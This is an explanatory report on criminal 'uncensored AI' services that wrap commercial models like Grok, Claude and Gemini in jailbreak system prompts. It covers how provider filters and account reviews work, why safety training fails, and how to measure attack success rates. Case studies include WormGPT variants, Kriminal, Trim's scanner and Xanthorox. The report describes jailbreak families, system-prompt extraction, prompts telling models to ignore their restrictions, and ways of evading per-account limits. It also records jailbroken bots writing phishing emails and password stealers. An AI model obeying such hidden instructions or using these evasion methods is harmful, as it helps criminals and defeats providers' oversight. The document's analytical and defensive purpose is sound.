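# Jailbreak services and wrapper tools built on commercial AI APIs

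## How hosted language models are filtered, and what a wrapper is

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in response to written instructions. Few people run the strongest models themselves. In *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on the subject, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the hardware, data and engineering skill that such models require. The companies that make the models therefore mostly keep them on their own or rented servers and sell access over the internet. A company that does this is called a provider. Its customers connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model without a person typing in a chat window.

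Providers forbid some uses of their models, such as writing malware, and filter what the models produce. Some sellers offer bypass services to get around these filters. A bypass service is software that adds a jailbreak (input that gets a model to produce what its training or filters should prevent) to a customer's requests, passes them to a provider's model, and hides who is asking. Sellers market the result as an "uncensored" AI. These services have almost the same structure as ordinary AI products, so they are easiest to understand by looking at how an ordinary product handles a single request.

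### One request, there and back

When a customer asks the chat assistant on a travel agency's website about changing a flight, the customer controls only that message and sees only the reply.

The agency's program builds a request around the message. The sample requests in OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, include an API key, a system prompt and the user's question. The API key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the account. The system prompt, which OpenAI now calls the developer message, contains standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every user message. The agency's might tell the model to be polite and discuss only travel. Many applications also add earlier turns of the conversation, passages from company documents or text from web pages. The developer controls and can read the whole request, while the customer normally sees neither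 the key nor the system prompt.

The developer can also install optional checks that run before anything leaves the agency's servers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to a free moderation tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* that a small model screen the user's text before the main model receives it. Anthropic also suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts, or setting up human review inside the developer's company.

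The request first reaches the provider's interface, which checks the key, enforces volume limits and counts tokens, the short chunks of text by which providers bill. From this point on, the provider runs the systems that handle the request. It can see the full text and which account sent it, but not who typed the question, unless the developer attaches an identifier for that person. OpenAI recommends attaching one but does not require it, and advises developers to scramble it so that it carries no personal information.

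Next, a classifier, a separate model that scores text as allowed or prohibited, checks the request. On Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform that sells access to OpenAI's models, classifiers grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels from safe to high, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. An optional classifier checks for signs of a jailbreak. A prompt that scores too high produces an error instead of an answer. Microsoft says the default threshold for hate and violence is "medium" and customers can configure it, so developers on Azure partly control the provider's filter.

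On Anthropic's Fable models, classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never wrote can therefore trigger a block. As a milder measure than blocking, the company can immediately add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

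A request that passes reaches the model, which answers or refuses based on its training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published standard for how its models should act, directs them to follow users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe, limited answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives OpenAI the highest authority, followed by the developer and then the user, with a small set of hard rules that neither developer nor user can override. The travel agency may therefore limit its assistant to travel, but may not have it help with a bomb.

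Models may not follow that order reliably. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and says its production models do not yet fully match it, in part because no training process can cover every situation. Zhou and colleagues give a more basic reason. The system prompt, the user's message and any outside documents all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundaries between them, so a model follows the order of authority only because it was trained to. The model also has only the current interaction to rely on, which rarely shows the user's full situation or which safeguards exist elsewhere in the system. The provider controls the training, but the developer and the user both write part of the text that determines how the model responds.

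Classifiers score the answer too. Many applications stream their answers, displaying the text piece by piece as the model produces it. Azure streams the answer until a classifier flags something, then stops it. Anthropic's classifiers can end a response before the first word or partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial response. OpenAI may delay the stream for a user it suspects until extra checks have finished. Microsoft documents that if Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error note that says so.

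The content filter consists of trained refusals and classifiers, and a developer can usually tell which of them stopped a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the signs. A classifier block carries a machine-readable code and usually the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal by the model is plain text in the same format as any other answer. A request that fails input validation returns an error. The customer sees whatever the developer's program displays.

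Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, based on what the model can do. Developers can have many refused requests retried on another Claude model. In a few categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

By default, OpenAI also keeps logs of these exchanges for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and OpenAI calls the strictest form of this arrangement Zero Data Retention. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it limits what OpenAI can detect. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, although some misuse shows only across several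 interactions or accounts. To address this, in August 2026 it previewed an automated review of related interactions whose content its staff cannot read.

Account review looks for such patterns. On Azure, Microsoft tracks how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers, and authorised employees may then assess the flagged material. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

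OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that OpenAI may temporarily cut off a developer's whole organisation if the developer sends none of the optional identifiers, but may cut off only the user concerned if the developer sends them. Without identifiers, one abusive customer could take the travel agency's assistant offline for everybody, so an honest developer has a strong reason to tell its users apart.

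### Wrappers and gateways

The travel assistant is a wrapper, which is software that passes a user's requests to someone else's model and adds instructions or functions. The underlying model is called the backend model, whatever name appears on the screen. This is the normal way to build an AI product. Zhou and colleagues describe an industry in which providers host the models, developers wrap them in system prompts, document search and links to other software, and the public uses the resulting applications. A wrapper can be anything from a large piece of engineering to a system prompt with a logo and a payment page.

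Some developers reach models through another company's multi-provider gateway, which offers many providers' models through one interface. Developers can switch models by changing a name in the request instead of writing new code for each provider. Legitimate businesses use gateways this way to compare models or to keep a backup in case one fails. But gateways reduce what each party can verify. Zhou and colleagues note that customers of a reseller or gateway cannot confirm which model is answering without an additional proof mechanism. When the gateway calls the provider with its own key, the provider's records show the gateway's account rather than the developer or end user. Little research addresses these questions. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, a combined 13.3% dealt with whether customers get the model they pay for, with availability and cost, or with accountability.

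The same model can also have different filters depending on where the customer buys access. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its Fable models on August 6, 2026, starting with its own apps and developer platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

### From wrapper to bypass service

A bypass service is a wrapper built to get prohibited output from a model. Its operator writes standing instructions, as the travel agency does, but includes a jailbreak in them. The operator also attaches an API key, which may belong to someone who doesn't know it is being used. The operator adds no checks of its own and, because its customers all want prohibited output, has no reason to send the provider honest identifiers for them. The interface shows the service's brand but doesn't name the backend model. The provider receives a request with the usual parts in the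 usual order, so it has to judge the request by its content and the account's history.

Instead of jailbreaking a hosted model, criminals can use an uncensored one. This is an open-weight model (one that people can download and run without its maker's supervision) that was never trained to refuse requests or has had its refusals removed. No provider can ban its user. But Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, pointed out that larger models, which generally give better results, need more computing power. Criminals can also buy a model that other criminals say they have built, but Talos found a high level of fraud in that market. Talos concluded that many cybercriminals prefer to jailbreak legitimate models for these two reasons.

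WormGPT, the best-known name in the trade, went on sale in 2023 at 500 to 5,000 euros a licence on HackForums, an English-language forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools. Its developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on the open-weight model GPT-J 6B and had roughly 200 paying customers. The security firm SlashNext had also identified GPT-J as its basis, Security Affairs reported. The developer said the output was no different from that of any other uncensored AI, or of ChatGPT with a jailbreak. By August 2023 the service was blocking some subjects, including ransomware and murder, while its seller still promised forum buyers malware that antivirus programs would miss. One of its creators then shut it down. Two later variants that carried the name were adaptations of existing models, xAI's Grok and Mistral AI's Mixtral,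 according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged*.

A seller who builds on a provider's hosted model does not have to run one, but the provider can refuse the requests or close the accounts. Such a service needs four things. The first is a jailbreak that works on the backend model, and a replacement when the provider's training or filters stop the old one from working. The second is a wrapper, which applies the jailbreak to every message so that the customer needs no skill and may never see it. The third is a supply of keys or accounts for accessing the model, which the operator can replace as the provider shuts them off. The fourth is a way to reach customers. The first WormGPT used a thread on HackForums and a channel on the messaging app Telegram.

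## Why a prompt can override a model's refusals

Jailbreaks mainly target a model's trained refusals. Training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but it does not usually remove what the model knows about the subject. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) write in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but the model can still write one, and some inputs can bring it out.

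### Two weaknesses in safety training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous and varied body of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training can fail, and most later explanations start from these.

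Wei and colleagues called one reason competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by surrounding a prohibited request with harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would break. If the model starts to comply, its pretraining favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. To check that the instructions themselves mattered, the researchers reversed the content of one such set but kept its form. The original instructions drew prohibited answers from GPT-4 on a quarter of 32 test requests, and the reversed version drew none.

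The other reason is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers fewer ways of reading and writing text than pretraining does. When a request arrives in a form that only pretraining covered, the model may understand it and answer, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one common text encoding. The stronger GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered, so its greater ability created a new weakness.

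For this reason, they argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem. A more capable model can do more things that safety training has to cover, and it still has to trade safety against its other objectives. They also argued that any system checking a model's text should be about as sophisticated as the model, since a weaker one can miss things the model understands.

Researchers tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 requests and labelled the answers by hand. For every request, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Claude had apparently been trained against harmful role play, because it refused every attack of that kind and even a harmless question asked in the same way, but other methods still worked on it.

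Those models are long out of date. Wei and colleagues could also confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies kept the models' workings private. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and stated that the exact reasons for failure were not understood well enough.

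Shida and colleagues tested mismatched generalization on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They combined well-known techniques that had little effect alone, and reported that success rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. The test was small, as these percentages correspond to one and five of seven categories of harm. Still, it supports the idea that a model can learn to resist familiar techniques separately without learning to resist them together. The researchers attribute the rise to the combination overloading the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not measure that.

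*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that researchers have found signals inside models that control refusal, and have separated them from the signals that mark a request as harmful. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal but leave the judgement of harm in place, so a model can register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. This fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization, because the model has still recognized the harm.

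In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI calls harmful instructions particularly challenging because they put empowering users in direct conflict with preventing harm. In its 2026 account of that document, OpenAI acknowledged that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in situations that training did not include.

### When the developer is the adversary

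Honest developers need the model to obey the system prompt, so OpenAI trains its models to treat much of their normal behaviour, such as tone and level of detail, as defaults that a developer may change. A jailbreak in the system prompt exploits this obedience. The model has to determine from the text whether it contains an unusual product's settings or an attempt to get around the rules that no developer may override.

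Zhou and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies generally assume a malicious user and an honest provider. Wei and colleagues did not let their attacker change the system prompt, but they tested one hostile system prompt for comparison. With that prompt, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 53% of the requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88%.

More recently, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described tests that put jailbreaks in either the user's message or the system message. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of this kind, the model gave prohibited answers to at most 2% of requests with the jailbreak in the user's message and 0% with it in the system message.

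The same document reports an automated audit, in which software built detailed scenarios to push the model towards misconduct. With a system prompt that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, against 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. Without such a prompt, Grok 4.20's rate was 18% in the audit's agent scenarios, where a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. xAI attributes the increase to the model following system prompts better. This is one company's result on one model, but the mechanism is worrying because the same ability makes a model useful to the travel agency.

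### Families of jailbreak

Attackers use several kinds of jailbreak, often in combination. Some use a false role or pretext to present a prohibited request as part of a legitimate job, lesson or story. Others start with harmless subjects and move gradually towards the prohibited one, so that no single message reveals the aim. Others disguise the wording of a request but keep its meaning clear to the model. Attackers also use software to generate and test many variations until one works.

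Online communities have collected many such prompts, and some of the simplest are still used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who gave Google's Gemini model a false expert role and a made-up research project to get help finding security flaws.

Some attacks found on open-weight models also work on closed ones, which researchers call transfer attacks. Certain automated searches need access to a model's internal calculations, which providers don't give their customers, but an attacker can run the search on a downloaded model and try the result on a closed one. Shida and colleagues note that newer models resist the best-known attacks of this type better than older ones did. Transfer matters even when it is unreliable, because providers can't see or count the attempts an attacker makes on a private computer.

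### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's effectiveness as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtained a prohibited answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate normally counts requests, not individual attacks. If one of 50 attempts at a request works, many studies count that request as a full success.

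How researchers count successes can determine which jailbreak method appears more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other method had only one response per request, so the comparison could not show which was more effective.

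A person or program must also decide what counts as a prohibited answer, and that choice can change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one family of attacks, based on translation into less common languages, in several ways. A program that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases gave it 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 neither refused the request nor answered it, but only translated it back into English.

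Language-model judges also give conflicting verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that used the same underlying model and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human labels. The best methods split the decision into parts, for example by checking for a refusal separately from rating the quality of the answer.

Even a judge with a known accuracy can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it correctly identifies 90% of successes on the first model but also counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it correctly identifies 76% of successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes, it will report 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use rates like these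 to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear to differ.

The test requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be plainly acceptable. A test that includes acceptable requests counts answers to them as safety failures.

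xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model gave disallowed help in 0.04% of standard jailbreak tests, 1.0% of longer multi-turn attacks and 3.9% of tests from a public collection called StrongREJECT. The standard rate had fallen from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the StrongREJECT rate had risen from 1.5%, so quoting only one of them would mislead readers about whether the safeguards had improved.

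### Why repeated tries matter

A jailbreak that rarely works on a single try can still succeed if an attacker repeats it many times. Suppose that it has a 2% chance of working each time, and that earlier results do not affect later ones. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 - (1 - p)^K. The table applies this formula to the 2% jailbreak, with and without a filter that makes each try one-tenth as likely to work.

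| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Real attempts are rarely independent of each other. An attacker may learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But if the model refuses the same wording for the same reason every time, repeating it achieves little. The provider may also notice the failures and close the account.

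Requests also differ in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several leading models of the time. The formula described each request well, but a few requests had extremely low chances of success and lowered the average success rate. If half the requests have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 2%. But after 100 tries, the attacker can expect to succeed on about 49% of the requests, instead of the 87% expected if every request had a 2% chance. The average success rate for one try therefore cannot predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed, or which requests will keep failing.

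Experiments show that repeating a request can be enough to get past a model's refusals. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each without any jailbreak. The same requests had scored zero in their main test. After 100 tries, the stricter judge found at least one prohibited answer for half of them. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since its errors also add up over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as prohibited has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 answers.

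A filter therefore has to limit how often an attacker can try, as well as block individual tries. As the table shows, a filter that is ten times better at blocking loses its advantage against an attacker who can try ten times as often. Classifiers built to catch jailbreaks can reduce the chance of success per try, but software can easily repeat requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code that exploits them. This shows how much traffic automation can produce, although the prompts were not repeated attempts at one jailbreak.

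An attacker who can keep getting new accounts can also easily weaken per-account limits, and Google found some attackers automating this step. The provider therefore needs to link related failed attempts across accounts before one succeeds.

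## How bypass services are built

Security researchers have examined a few bypass services closely enough to see which parts the operators made and which they took from elsewhere.

### Two chatbots that used the WormGPT name

After the first WormGPT closed in 2023, other sellers reused the name. A seller called xzin0vich advertised a WormGPT on the cybercrime forum BreachForums in October 2024, and another called keanu advertised a different one there in February 2025. Simonovich (2025) examined both services for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*.

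Customers used both Xzin0vich's and Keanu's services through Telegram chatbots. Xzin0vich charged by subscription or single payment and ran a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, some of whom may never have bought anything. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, the advertisement offered information about cyberattacks and how to defend against them, and disclaimed legal responsibility for what users did. Keanu's bot introduced itself as an "Uncensored Assistant".

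Simonovich got access to both bots and asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from Windows 11 computers. Both provided them. He then used a jailbreak to ask keanu's bot which model it ran on, and it replied that it used xAI's Grok. A few days later he got it to reveal its system prompt, which gave the bot a character and told it to get around Grok's restrictions. After a few more days he used a jailbreak to obtain a different system prompt, in which the operator had tried to stop the bot from disclosing its instructions simply by adding more instructions.

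The other bot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot's output also described it as using two specialised sub-networks for each token and having eight key-value heads, which help a model relate tokens to one another. Both details match Mixtral's design. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that the bot ran on Mixtral. He thought the seller had probably trained it further on criminal material, but presented no direct evidence of that.

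The operators added little more than a Telegram interface, a character and a jailbreak to Grok or Mixtral. As Simonovich explained in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the sellers had not found software vulnerabilities in either model.

Keanu's bot sent its conversations to xAI's API. Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise the system prompts and revoke the keys, but he expected repeated rounds of evasion and blocking. Mistral has less power over an open-weight model such as Mixtral. If xzin0vich ran a private copy, the bot was not getting around any provider's filter, so it was not strictly a bypass service. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered requests for comment from The Record or CyberScoop.

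### Kriminal

Kriminal sells AI to criminals on a public website that Google indexes. The site has a login page, a status page and a list of version updates, like an ordinary software startup's, and it promises unfiltered answers. ThreatDown, the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, described the service in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* in August 2026.

Customers pay in cryptocurrency, either by the month or at about ten cents a message. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) lists five tiers. In the table, the cost per message is the monthly price divided by the advertised number of messages.

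| Tier | Monthly price | Messages a month | Cost per message | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | None | Standard mode |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents | Adds a "conspiracy" mode |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents | Adds role play, web search and coding |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents | Adds image generation |
| Ghost | $99.00 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents | Adds four agent personas |

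Kriminal's Ghost tier costs more per message than the tier below it, so its buyers are paying extra for the personas. Kriminal's code describes the personas as specialists in tracing money, exploiting software flaws, analysing documents and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Kriminal also sells dossiers on people or organisations for 55 to 90 cents each and cryptocurrency tracing for 12 cents. Customers can run code in the browser. They can also connect Kriminal to ordinary programming tools, because it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API.

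The site advertised more than 18,400 messages and more than 2,300 active users. Nobody outside Kriminal has verified these figures. If accurate, they average about eight messages per user, far below the 200 a month in the cheapest paid tier.

Kriminal's operators described it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown checked this claim against the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. The code listed Kriminal's suppliers, with the address of the page where the operators could buy more credit from each one.

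The list named xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats and agent tasks. For some specialist work, it listed Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3, which Kriminal reached through a multi-provider gateway. The company Tavily supplied web search. Another part of the code included Anthropic's Claude as an option for long documents, at 15 cents a message. Kriminal labeled Grok "NEXUS" and Claude "CIPHER" for customers.

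ThreatDown's researchers also asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its underlying model, and it answered that it was Grok 4. It named Tavily as its search supplier and disclosed a system prompt that told the model to ignore its restrictions. Kriminal adds the same block of text to every request.

xAI's rules forbid both parts of this business. Its acceptable use policy bans jailbreaking and reselling Grok's output, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) pointed out. When that article appeared, neither AI company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal.

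### Trim's scanning product

The seller known as Trim started by posting a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, on a Russian-language cybercrime forum in March 2026. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the post to March 13, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives March 31. Trim also suggested other models for requests that Claude refused and told readers where to buy grey-market Claude keys. Trim said the aim was to earn the forum's trust.

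On June 21 Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which looks for weaknesses in websites. A "pentest", or penetration test, is a simulated attack that security professionals carry out with the owner's permission, but Trim advertised the product to criminals. A user chooses a web domain and, according to Trim, receives a report in under ten minutes.

Most of the product is ordinary security software. Fourteen scanning tools perform tasks ranging from gathering public information about the target to guessing passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious weaknesses, and the open-weight model GLM-5 writes reports on how to exploit them.

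This design gives the operator more control than a chatbot does. Kriminal's customers write their own requests, and a clumsy or explicit one may trigger a refusal. Trim's software can write the requests to both models, so the customer never needs to see a prompt. Its requests to Claude may also resemble a legitimate security company's, which would make it harder for Anthropic to tell them apart.

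Trim said the instructions for Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Maor considers this a significant escalation, because attackers who know the exact wording of a model's rules can design requests to get around them. But he overstates the system prompt's importance when he calls it the primary mechanism that tells Fable 5 what it must never do, since Anthropic's filters also include trained refusals and classifiers, which a leaked system prompt does not reveal. Trim's product also used Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's rules would be only partly relevant.

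Maor's account is based on Trim's forum posts. He reports no test of the product and no response from Anthropic. He describes the platform as commercially deployed, but Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money from it. The posts show that Trim was trying to turn a jailbreak into a business, but not that the product had paying customers or worked as advertised.

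### How investigators identify the backend model

Outside researchers usually cannot see the requests that leave an operator's server. They have to infer the backend from the seller's claims, the chatbot's answers and the website's code, any of which can be misleading.

Sellers have commercial reasons to name or hide a model. Claude's reputation could help Trim attract buyers, so Trim had a reason to advertise it whether or not the product used it much. Kriminal presented itself as independent, so it had a reason to conceal Grok. Some claims are too vague to identify a model. The seller of the DIG AI service said it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo", according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI*. OpenAI has sold GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but no model with that exact name.

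It is easy to ask a chatbot which model it runs on, but its answer can be wrong. A language model cannot normally inspect the server it runs on, so it answers from its training and the text it is given. Its training data may contain conversations with other companies' models, and an operator can instruct it to give any name. ThreatDown therefore treated Kriminal's answers about itself as suggestive rather than conclusive.

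A leaked system prompt is more useful because it may show which model the operator believed the service used. An operator would have little reason to tell a model not to answer like Mixtral unless it was Mixtral, or had been when the operator wrote the instruction. However, both of Simonovich's pieces of evidence for Mixtral came from the same chatbot. A different model with the word "Mixtral" in its instructions could have repeated facts about Mixtral's design from its training data. The technical details therefore add less support than if the researchers had obtained them separately.

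Code can also be misleading, because it may list a model the service has stopped using or never used. Kriminal's public code shows what its operators set up the website to offer, but only the requests from its server would show which model answered each customer.

Methods that can fail for different reasons give a stronger result when they agree. Suppose that reading the code and questioning the chatbot each identify the right company 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of four wrong companies at random. Both will be right 64% of the time and will pick the same wrong company 1% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right in 64 cases out of 65, or about 98%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation works only if the errors are independent, which they are not when someone asks the same chatbot the same question twice.

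Kriminal's code and chatbot both indicated that the service used Grok. The operators could have faked both, but they were telling buyers that they did not use another company's API, so they had little reason to plant evidence that they did. This is strong evidence that xAI made the main model, but it does not establish which version Kriminal used. The code listed Grok 3 models, while the chatbot named Grok 4. The list may have been out of date, or the chatbot may have been wrong.

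The evidence that Kriminal used Claude is weaker. ThreatDown wrote that Claude handled Kriminal's long-document work, but only the code supports this. As SecureWorld noted, the chatbot did not confirm it, and the code does not show how Kriminal got access. ThreatDown's published supplier list includes billing pages for xAI, the gateway and Tavily, but none for Anthropic. Kriminal may have reached Claude through someone else, stopped using it, or sent those requests to a cheaper model while charging customers the higher price.

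A provider can settle such questions by checking its own records, as Google did with Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service whose seller claimed to run custom-built models on private servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, tested it for the security company Trend Micro. They found a jailbreak in its system prompt and asked why someone with full control of a model would need one. The chatbot repeatedly answered that it used Gemini Pro, which Google runs only on its own infrastructure.

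Sancho and colleagues sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had accessed its models in violation of its policies. Google did not confirm the model version the researchers had inferred, or rule out their suggestion that Xanthorox might switch between several backends. In February 2026, Google wrote that services like Xanthorox claimed to be independent but relied on jailbroken commercial APIs.

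Identifying the model behind a bypass service shows which provider is able to act, because only the provider supplying the service can close its account. A company defending its own network may reasonably have other priorities. Aviv Nahum, head of the security startup Above Security, told SiliconANGLE that he would not spend much time identifying the model. He would rather know which identity an attacker was using, what access it had and whether its behaviour made sense.

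### What the services have in common

Bypass services combine a backend with hidden instructions, added functions and a brand. The operator can change any of these without rebuilding the others.

Sellers have put the WormGPT name on services that used GPT-J, Grok and Mixtral. Kriminal's labels would also let its operators replace the model behind "NEXUS" without telling customers. But the old jailbreak may not work on the new model, and the answers may be worse.

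Because the hidden instructions are text on the operator's side, one edit can change the service for every customer at once. Keanu's bot had a new system prompt within days. Kriminal sends the same instructions to several companies' models, which saves effort if the instructions work on all of them. The answers ThreatDown published came from the default model, so they do not show whether the instructions also work on the others.

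Many of the added functions do not need a jailbreak. Trim's scanners are conventional software, and Kriminal pays another company for web search. Sancho and colleagues thought search was risky for Xanthorox because requests involving malicious websites could reveal the service to Google. Xanthorox had a setting for internet access, but it only returned an error when they tried it. Kriminal's arrangement suggests that operators can offer search anyway, although the model provider may still see the results if the operator passes them to the model.

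Buyers can still recognise a service by its brand when the backend changes. Rapid7, a security company, describes the trade as mainly packaging and selling access, with little new technology. It found that many services were short-lived or deceptive, or were rebranded versions of others.

Operators also rent most of the services around the model. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* examined storefronts including WormGPT, Kriminal, Xanthorox and DadGPT, and found that they relied on established companies for models, hosting and other services. Each supplier sees only part of the operation. Kriminal's payment company can see that a customer paid but not what they bought, and its network provider can see traffic but not its purpose. ThreatDown argues that closing Kriminal would take about a dozen separate complaints because there is no single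 criminal server to seize.

### Services that run their own model

Some sellers avoid providers by using open-weight models. Trellix, another security company, described one such product, APEX AI. Each buyer runs their own copy of the software, so it can keep working even if the seller disappears.

A service that runs open-weight models may still use hidden instructions. Nytheon AI offered several legitimate models under one name, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. Its system prompt of about 1,000 tokens included instructions to ignore content policies. A jailbreak in a system prompt therefore suggests only that the operator expects the model to refuse some requests, and does not prove that the service uses a provider's API.

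These designs can be difficult to tell apart. The security company Sophos found one example, Luciferus, on a hacking forum in August 2026 and reported on it in *Devil’s advocate?*. The seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claimed it used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos could not verify this claim or the seller's claims about performance and privacy.

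The prices also differed between the forum advertisement and the service's website. The advertisement offered three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, as well as a private model that the seller would train on a buyer's data. The website listed the three subscriptions under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14, and did not mention the private model.

Sophos tested Luciferus's cheapest tier by asking for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The service returned source code and an explanation in Russian of how such malware works. Sophos did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it worked. The test also does not show whether the model was uncensored, because keanu's jailbroken Grok had answered malicious requests too.

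Sophos assessed with low confidence that Luciferus used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It thought the service appeared to run an uncensored model locally, which would make it more stable than a service that depends on a jailbreak, because a provider's update could not suddenly restore the model's refusals. But using Qwen would not prove that the model runs locally, because Alibaba also sells access to Qwen over the internet. If Luciferus uses that access rather than its own copy, Alibaba could close its account.

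## How bypass services get access to models: stolen keys, pooled accounts and relays

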